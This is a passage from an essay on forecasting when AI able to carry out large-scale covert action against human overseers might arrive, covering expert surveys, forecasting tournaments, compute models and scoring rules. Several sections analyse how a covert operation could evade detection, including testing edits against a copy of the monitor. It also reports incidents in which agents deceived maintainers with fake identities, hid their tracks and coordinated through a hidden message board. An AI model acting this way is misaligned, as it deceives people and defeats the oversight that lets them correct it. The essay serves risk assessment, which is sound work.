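*F*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

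*F*(*t*) is the average probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t*, and the published median is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The average is 41%, but the middle answer is 20%. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* tests using medians instead of averages. This changes the results substantially, but the analysis reports very low confidence that it is an improvement.

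People also tend to imply later dates when asked for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year than when asked for the year it will arrive. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts the date for a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

AI Impacts found a much larger difference when it asked about jobs. It asked some respondents when all human occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 median was 2116, 69 years after the median for all tasks. But an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

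Sarma and colleagues say that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. A likelier explanation is that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and novelists, and perhaps of licensing rules and public resistance. Carlsmith noticed the same inconsistency in results published in 2017 and advised against giving the exact numbers much weight.

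The gap suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind and based their answers on what the question emphasised. If so, another wording could have produced another date, and quoting 2047 alone is misleading. The reanalysis merges the two questions and recommends giving a range. With the questions merged, the 2023 respondents gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

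Changes between surveys are more informative than the predicted dates, because the questions stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the median for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Some of this shift could come from a change in participants, since AI Impacts widened its invitations from two publication venues to six. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the surveys, which gave researchers an obvious reason to change their minds.

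*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of 2040 to 2050 for a weaker kind of machine intelligence, with a nine in ten chance by 2075. A decade later, researchers gave a date in the same range for a harder milestone.

Critics also doubt that the respondents represent the field. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) noted that only 15% of those invited took part, and suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI would have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts took steps to reduce this bias, and its *FAQ* defends the method by comparing respondents with people who did not reply. Such a comparison can detect differences in seniority or field, but it cannot show what dates the other 85% would have given.

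Another weakness of surveys is the delay in publishing their results. In October 2025 AI Impacts still described the results of its December 2024 survey as coming soon. The respondents answered before any of the models discussed in earlier sections existed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd also says that AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

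### Tournaments and panels

Researchers answering a survey spend only a few minutes on it and have no reason to defend their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to improve on this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams where they could read and challenge each other's reasons, and then revised their forecasts. The institute used the median forecast of the superforecasters and the median forecast of the experts.

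Months of discussion did little to narrow the disagreement between the groups. The AI experts' median chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. If the groups had disagreed because one hadn't heard the other's good arguments, that group should have moved. Carlsmith likewise found the written arguments of the superforecasters who judged his report mostly unpersuasive. He became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change his estimate much.

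The tournament may not have tested persuasion very well. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's article said that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that most superforecasters had not engaged deeply with the arguments. Another participant complained instead that the large number of questions about how humanity might end felt like pressure to take the idea seriously.

The two groups appear to differ on dates too, although direct comparisons are hard to find. In 2023 the superforecasters recruited by Good Judgment gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070. The AI researchers surveyed that year gave a 50% chance by 2047 to a milestone that is probably harder to reach. Superforecasters earned that title by forecasting events such as elections, wars and price changes months or a few years ahead. Assuming slow change usually works for such questions, but it is not much use for a technology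 that may speed up its own development. AI experts know the technology better, but people who expect it to matter are more likely to choose the field, which may bias their forecasts.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better for learning which group to trust, because its members answer new questions every month and many of the answers can be checked within a year or two. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. The institute reports median answers and analyses participants' written reasons, which had reached 1.7 million words.

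In 2025 the median expert on a forecasting panel expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the 2025 level, and to provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. The panel expected rapid change, but the great majority of its answers predicted far less progress than the heads of AI companies did. According to Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did.

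About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half comes from disagreement between experts. If variation means variance, the spread of the whole panel's views is about 1.4 (√2) times as wide as a typical expert's. A reader who consults only one expert will therefore get a range that is too narrow, even if that expert is honest about their doubts.

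*Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, says the average expert sees a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. A commenter objected that the post misreports the answers. The question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, which is different from the probability of that scenario. For example, a panellist who was sure that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

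The rapid scenario is the closest LEAP comes to describing the abilities needed for large-scale covert action. Panellists expected a sizeable minority of their colleagues to judge that such progress had occurred by 2030, but their answers do not give a probability that it will occur.

### Two older models

Open Philanthropy also tried to replace overall impressions with explicit calculations. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model uses the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, 30 years of human learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra treated this as one of several possible requirements. The most demanding, about 10⁴¹ operations, assumed that training would have to repeat the computation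 done by every nervous system in evolutionary history.

She assigned a weight to each possibility, projected how quickly computing would become cheaper and budgets would grow, and calculated when a developer could afford the training. Her median was around 2050, and Carlsmith reports that her model implied more than a 65% chance by 2070. The weak point is the range of requirements, which spans a factor of 10¹⁷. The date therefore depends greatly on the weights, which were a matter of judgement.

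Tom Davidson's report of 2021 ignored the details of AI altogether. It asked how likely success would look to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1/*m*, and that *n* years have passed without success. A version of a rule devised by the mathematician Laplace gives the chance of success in the next *k* years:

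*P* = *k* / (*m* + *n* + *k* − 1)

With *m* at 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Setting *m* at 100 raises it to 9%, and 1,000 lowers it to 1.5%. Davidson chose plausible values of *m* by looking at other ambitious research goals. He also measured effort by the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, both of which were growing quickly, and arrived at about 8% by 2036. He offered this figure as a starting point for people to adjust using evidence about AI itself. A great deal of such evidence has appeared since.

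In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, and her naive extrapolation of 2026 was far more aggressive. Davidson has since turned to modelling how AI could speed up its own development. Lifland and colleagues used his simple model for one of their 2027 dates, though that date is not necessarily his own forecast.

The older models are now useful only as a guide to how hard the question looked before the evidence of the last few years. Someone who now gives a very low chance of AGI by 2036 would have to believe that this evidence is almost uninformative or that it supports later dates.

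### Predictions by company leaders

The earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Such predictions are hard to assess because the speakers rarely define AGI or give a probability.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as able to use any tool available to a person working remotely and to carry out tasks lasting weeks on its own. In his description, millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system would be close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and would almost certainly be capable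 of large-scale covert action against human overseers.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's prediction testable. It interprets powerful AI as AI that could fully or almost fully automate AI research, remote scientific work in most relevant fields, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction was wrong. Anthropic did not state a probability. Redwood Research assumed about 50%, because Anthropic sometimes wrote "we expect" and sometimes only "could".

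In late 2025, Redwood Research gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, mainly because that would require progress far above the trend. The trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, meaning that AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take human experts 16 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, nine months ahead of the trend, so the 6% estimate is out of date.

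Anthropic's date also looks early. Redwood Research sketched a path that would meet it. By September 2026, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a capable newcomer to the company many months. By December it would have automated research engineering, and by February 2027 all AI research. The longest time horizon METR had published by late November was about a working week. Redwood Research halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own engineering tasks, which would give two or three days. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, AI there still needed human direction to contribute much to the most important parts of model training. The path would therefore require months of progress in weeks.

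Company leaders do have information that other forecasters lack, including unreleased models, unpublished experimental results and plans for buying chips. METR's assessment of Anthropic is a reason to take this advantage seriously, since METR found much more acceleration inside the company than outsiders had expected. Todd judges that leaders' recent predictions have been only a little too optimistic.

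Leaders of AI companies also have a strong interest in predicting early dates. Belief that powerful AI is near helps a company raise money, attract staff and influence policy. But predicting dangerous technology also invites regulation, and a wrong date can embarrass the person who gave it. Even if every leader were sincere, there would still be a selection bias. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, so the people who run such companies are probably the ones who expect it soonest.

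AI company leaders' inside knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next year or so, because the models and chips involved already exist or are on order. It helps much less in predicting whether AI will spread from research to every other kind of skilled work, and Anthropic's prediction depends on that spread as well as on near-term progress. A leader's statement that coding will soon be automated therefore deserves more weight than the same leader's date for AI that outperforms experts at everything.

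### The forecasts side by side

The milestones below differ too much for an average of their dates to be meaningful. A date without a percentage is a median, except in the company leaders' predictions and the last row. The last row gives the year in which the forecasters think the milestone will probably arrive.

| Method | Milestone | Date | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey (Müller and Bostrom) | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | Published 2016 |
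| Comparison with the brain (Cotra) | Transformative AI | Around 2050 | 2020 |
| Priors from past research (Davidson) | AGI | 8% by 2036 | 2021 |
| Individual judgement (Carlsmith) | APS systems feasible | 65% by 2070 | 2021 |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2060 | 2022 |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | HLMI | 2047 | 2023 |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | All occupations automatable | 2116 | 2023 |
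| Superforecasters (Good Judgment) | APS systems feasible | 80% by 2070 | 2023 |
| Superforecasters (Good Judgment) | AGI | 40% by 2070 | 2023 |
| Researcher survey (AI Impacts) | AI solves a major unsolved mathematics problem | About 2054 | 2024 |
| Expert panel (LEAP) | AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% by 2040 | 2025 |
| Company leaders (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic) | AGI | By about 2030 | By April 2025 |
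| Company prediction (Anthropic) | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | 2025 |
| Models and judgement (Lifland and colleagues) | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | 2027 | 2026 |

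## Why might such systems come late or never be built?

Some people who accept the evidence of rapid progress still expect highly capable AI much later than 2027. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion between Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mainly about whether an explosion in AI capabilities would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

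People who expect such systems to come late or never give several reasons. AI may continue to lack an ability that covert action requires, or its abilities may not give it much power. Chips or money may run short. Governments and companies may also decide not to build such systems.

### Learning, judgement and reliability

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI agents were not intelligent enough, could not use computers properly and had no continual learning, so they did not remember what people told them (Fortune, 2025). He expected these problems to take about a decade to fix. Poor memory would handicap a long covert operation. Unlike a human conspirator, an agent that starts each session afresh would forget what it learned about an accountant while talking them out of querying an invoice.

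Karpathy also argued that reliability improves slowly. The forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents* quotes his phrase "march of nines", meaning that going from 90% to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. He said his team at Tesla added two or three nines in five years. The 500-action operation described earlier needs four nines (99.99%) per action for a 95% chance of staying hidden. At Tesla's pace, a system that now has one nine would need another five to seven and a half years.

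Ord's half-life model supports the idea that each extra nine of reliability takes about the same time, but that time depends on how fast time horizons are growing. For a task of fixed length, each extra nine requires a half-life about ten times as long, or 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, a nine takes nearly two years, much as it did at Tesla. If they double every 3.6 months, the rate reported in November 2026, a nine takes one year and the three missing nines take three years.

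Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. He called them "slop" in October 2025 but praised "alien tools" two months later (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). By March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined Anthropic's pre-training team, according to a Chinese profile, 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). In October he estimated that perhaps 5,000 people in the world had access to the strongest systems inside AI labs.

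His reversal came mostly from using agents to write software, so it does not show that agents can now learn on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He repeated the point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. A forecaster can therefore accept this gap and still give an early date.

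Agents can also make up for the lack of continual learning by taking notes. In the Hugging Face attack, agents recorded their discoveries on a message board and built on each other's work, but investigators were able to use the board to reconstruct the attack. As long as agents must write down what they learn, their overseers can read it. Continual learning that updated a model's weights would remove that protection, so it could increase covert capability more than it increased ordinary usefulness.

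Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks large language models are a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in July in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In a talk in Seoul on 12 October, covered in 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but that nobody has built a fully self-driving car. He concludes that understanding the world is much harder for machines than understanding language. His company, AMI Labs, is developing "world models", which would learn physical and causal rules and use them to predict the results of actions.

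LeCun accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics, and a covert operation could take place almost entirely on computers, where being unable to drive would hardly matter. His objection is stronger where an operation depends on predicting how people will react. The Hugging Face agents' mistaken beliefs about their scorer are the sort of error he would expect. But he is trying to build systems without this weakness, so his view implies that AI capable of such operations would come later and use a different technology, not that it could never be built.

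### How far does success in mathematics carry over?

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the best evidence against the claim that language models cannot reason. In early August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the solutions extraordinarily impressive and said he had not necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude.

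The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that this success will spread far. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months. The project also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for Lean. Biology and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likens the result to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

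The blogger jay kruer makes a similar argument about AI's earlier Navier–Stokes result in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026). kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI agents, because the theorem already states exactly what counts as success. Most work has no such specification, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. By kruer's account, a typical processor project employs about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer. kruer also thinks models generalise well only to tasks close to those they were trained on.

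The comparison with Deep Blue understates recent progress in AI. Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose language models now write software, hack computers and prove theorems. They have not always needed human guidance either. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Retraction Watch (2026) counts solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%.

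That 9% also shows why mathematical success may not carry over to covert action. A mathematician can throw away a failed proof and lose only the computing time. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a checker recognises a correct proof, the model has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. If each of 500 covert actions instead has a 1% chance of exposing the operation, the operation has only a 0.7% chance of staying hidden.

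An AI can fail at some covert tasks with little consequence. It could rehearse a break-in on its own copy of the target's software, or test an edit against a copy of the monitor that would inspect it. The mathematical results should therefore move the forecast dates for hacking and software sabotage earlier by more than those for long operations among people, because an AI cannot test in the same way whether an engineer will become suspicious.

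Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) offers some direct evidence about social skills. It quotes the AI Security Institute's account of the hacking exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts. An agent researched the people who maintained a real software project, invented several identities and used them to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Models are acquiring some of the skills of deception by other routes, even though Marcus is right that proving theorems does not teach them to negotiate. The agent's judgement was less impressive, since its use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, set off the institute's first security alert.

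### From ability to power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI would change the world gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate species or a potential superintelligence. They accept that AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, but they argue that people have to build products around a new capability, reorganise their work and deal with regulation before it has much economic effect.

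A covert AI could be better than any human at planning and still lack the resources to carry out its plans. A system trying to run 10,000 copies of itself outside the company that developed it would need chips, which belong to cloud providers that check their customers' identities. It would also need money, and a bank can freeze an account. It may need someone to sign a contract or replace a broken machine. All of this takes time and depends on people who might refuse or become suspicious, some of whom will have AI tools that look for fraud.

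In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the argument from slow adoption has a limit, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. The same applies to an AI acting covertly. If it works inside its developer, as in the software company example, it already has chips, accounts and permission to use them.

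AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the premise of slow adoption and the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits. One piece of evidence is revenue. In a spring 2026 discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* forecasters argued that fast revenue growth should count for much more than anecdotes about businesses struggling to use AI. The blog's author agreed that the figures were extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought them low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied. Both observations can be true if AI is spreading quickly but something still prevents it from having the effect its test scores would suggest.

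In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise their position in response to the incidents of 2026. They say they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a model is released. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking, because they gave too little weight to the unevenness of its abilities. They still think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, which gave society time to react.

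The first admission weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's case more than they allow, because defenders limit an AI's power only if they put defences in place. Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and LeCun agrees that such incidents are preventable. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as calling the agents' sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) "leaky and horribly designed". But OpenAI had the money and expertise to build better ones and had not done so. Anyone whose forecast relies on careful defenders has to explain why others would do better than OpenAI.

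Narayanan (2026) adds another condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no milestone reached in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument is less reassuring about covert action than about jobs, because covert action could begin in the laboratory.

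The gap between ability and power is still the best reason to think that large-scale covert action might never become feasible. Better oversight raises the skill required, so AI could keep improving without ever becoming skilled enough. Defenders would need AI about as good as the systems they watch, and they would have to be willing to use it and have reason to trust it. If the monitoring AIs were copies of the model they watch, they could share its blind spots.

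### How long could an operation stay hidden?

The earlier 500-action example assumed that each step carries the same independent risk of detection. If that risk is 1%, an operation of 100 steps stays hidden 37% of the time, and one of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. The chance of staying hidden falls below 50% at 69 steps.

In practice, the risks of detection at each step are not independent, which can help the AI. Suppose half of all companies would notice 2% of its steps, while the other half never read the relevant logs. The average risk is still 1%, but the operation has at least a 50% chance of staying hidden however long it lasts. For the same average risk, long operations are more likely to succeed when the risk varies between settings. Anthropic did not notice the January incident for seven months, which shows that such a blind spot can persist.

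Dependence can also help the defenders. After an alert, people look back at actions that had seemed innocent, as AISI's staff did after the Tor alert. Traces also build up, so later steps may be riskier than early ones. The last column of this table assumes the risk starts near zero and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, so it averages about 1% over the first 100 steps.

| Steps | Constant 1% risk | 2% risk in half of companies, none in the rest | Risk that rises with each step |
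|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 36% |
| 200 | 13% | 51% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% | Less than 0.01% |

All three cases have almost the same average risk over the first 100 steps but very different risks over 500. Forecasters therefore can't learn much about long operations from estimates of how often monitors catch a single suspicious action. They also need to know whether the misses cluster in the same places and whether investigators follow up on alerts.

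An AI could also try several times. If 100 unrelated groups of agents each attempted a 500-step operation with a constant 1% risk of detection at each step, there would be a 48% chance that at least one stayed hidden. But about 99 would be caught, and a company that discovered the first few would probably search for the rest. The strategy works only if one discovery does not lead to others, or if the company fails to act on what it finds. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known for many months before the incident became public that its agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board.

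### Chips and money

AI companies may also be unable to keep increasing their computing power as fast as they have, which could delay such systems. Time horizons and computing power have both grown exponentially since 2019, so slower growth in computing power could mean slower growth in time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this possibility in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

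They assume that a system's time horizon *Y* depends on its training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of its algorithms *A*. Algorithms improve at a rate that depends on the compute used for experiments, *E*, and on how hard new ideas have become to find:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiment compute grow together, which gives:

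growth rate of *Y* = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Since horizons and compute both grew steadily in the past, the coefficient on the growth rate of compute should be constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of horizons, and a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

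To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Algorithms stay almost the same within a family, so differences in horizon should come from compute. They estimated *ε* at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The relationship held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, but it seemed to weaken for the largest models. They do not regard the test as decisive, both because of this apparent weakening and because it covers only two families.

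They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. The one-month horizon at 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability it arrives seven years later than on the trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as results from the largest models suggested, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

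Horizons have since grown much faster than the trend behind those dates. On that trend, AI would reach a one-week horizon in about spring 2028 and a one-month horizon in 2029, but GPT-6 Astra reached roughly a working week by November 2026. If horizons keep doubling at least every seven months, AI will reach a one-month horizon by early 2028, about when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A shortage of compute would then mainly delay much longer horizons and very high reliability, both of which large-scale covert action probably needs.

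Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, so the doubling time has risen from less than five months to about nine. If research compute had grown at the same rate as chip sales, the model would predict that the growth of horizons had slowed by half, but it sped up. Companies may have devoted a larger share of their chips to research, or found ways to make progress that depend less on chips.

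Whitfill and colleagues' main model rules out the second explanation. It assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, does not limit progress, so there can be no software-only takeoff. They also give a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45%. On that version's figures, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep horizons growing at the old rate, compared with the 1.6-fold growth of OpenAI's staff. No company could hire that fast, but AI might supply the labour, at least for a time, if METR is right about how much AI already contributes at Anthropic.

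AI developers may run out of money before they run out of chips. A September 2025 article, "OpenAI's $350 billion computing cost problem", made the company's projections public. In spring 2026, Second Thoughts put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. A company that spent $50 billion on compute in one year and tripled its spending annually would need $1.35 trillion three years later. Falling chip prices could reduce that sum, but few investors could fund anything close to it.

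Companies can keep spending more than they earn only while investors expect large profits. Investors' confidence weakened in the autumn. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Marcus argues that AI is neither trustworthy enough for many uses nor profitable enough to justify the investment. If he is right about AI's limits, they could cause the financing to fail, and slower growth in compute would then make those limits last longer. But companies would still have their existing chips after a crash, so it would be more likely to delay covert capability than to prevent it.

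### Deliberate restraint

A technology can be feasible and affordable without anyone building it. Calls for restraint grew in 2026, some from the companies furthest ahead. *6/4* (2026), a newsletter post from June, quotes a leading AI developer as saying slowing development would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it. It adds that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said something similar. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

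Earlier appeals to slow AI development had little effect. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, observes that safety concerns have dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. The Hugging Face attack and the public resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon set off the latest round. Calls for a slowdown may have more force this time because the public has seen AI agents attack real organisations. But Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, reports that a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in Washington by late September. She also suspects that a slowdown could benefit certain AI companies, and such suspicion makes those companies' proposals harder to pass.

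Commercial incentives explain why the developer's support came with a condition. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and may not change when the system is built. Every developer capable of building it would therefore have to hold back. If there were five, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would is only 59%. An agreement that let them check on one another could improve those odds, because each would be more willing to wait if it knew the others were waiting.

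Governments have a similar problem, because a state that expects a rival to use autonomous hacking agents has a reason to build its own. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. A state would want agents that can stay hidden in a rival's networks for months. The people responsible for these agents would know what they were doing, so this would not be covert action in the sense used here, but the same skills could help the agents hide from those people too. Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree about timing, both think the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed.

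A treaty could limit the compute used for training, since large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given level of ability about 3.5-fold a year, with a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. At the central estimate, the limit would have to fall twelvefold every two years to remain equally strict. The limit might also slow algorithmic research, because experiments need compute. If it did not, it would only delay the systems.

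Companies could also build highly capable AI but try to avoid covert capability by keeping models' reasoning readable, restricting what agents may do and refusing to deploy systems they cannot monitor. Kapoor and Narayanan favour standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which would require some of these precautions. Such measures burden companies less than a general pause, and customers have their own reasons to want agents that do not hide things from them. Companies would face commercial pressure to drop the measures if they reduced speed or performance, for example if a model worked better when it reasoned in a form people could not read.

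## How can a long-range forecast be scored?

Forecasts of highly capable AI disagree by decades, and the forecasters have no track record on this question to judge them by. As Sarma and colleagues point out, artificial general intelligence is a one-time event that has not happened, so there are no correct forecasts of its date to learn from. Weather forecasters get a result every day, and the first rules for scoring stated probabilities come from meteorology. The same rules can score a forecast about AI once someone has decided whether the event happened, which forecasters call resolution. For covert capability, resolution may come years after the event or not at all.

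### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. If 20 independent events each have a true chance of 70%, usually between 10 and 18 of them will happen. A forecaster whose "70%" events really have a 60% chance would probably get a result in the same range.

Calibration is also not enough. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance every morning is calibrated but no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. A good scoring rule should reward both stating confidence accurately and telling wet days from dry ones.

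The most common rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

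Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that Brier wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A rule is strictly proper if an honest report is always the single best choice. Simpler rules often fail this test. If the score were just the distance between *p* and *y*, where lower is better, a forecaster who believed 30% would expect a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%. News reports often count a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, this method cannot distinguish between forecasts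 on the same side, so 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The 30% forecast gets a logarithmic score of 1.20 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on unlikely events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who gave it no chance gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters for catastrophes, because a precaution that makes sense at the higher risk may not be justified at the lower one.

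The choice of rule can even decide who wins. Suppose two forecasters each give the same probability to ten events, and one of the ten happens:

| Probability given to each event | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
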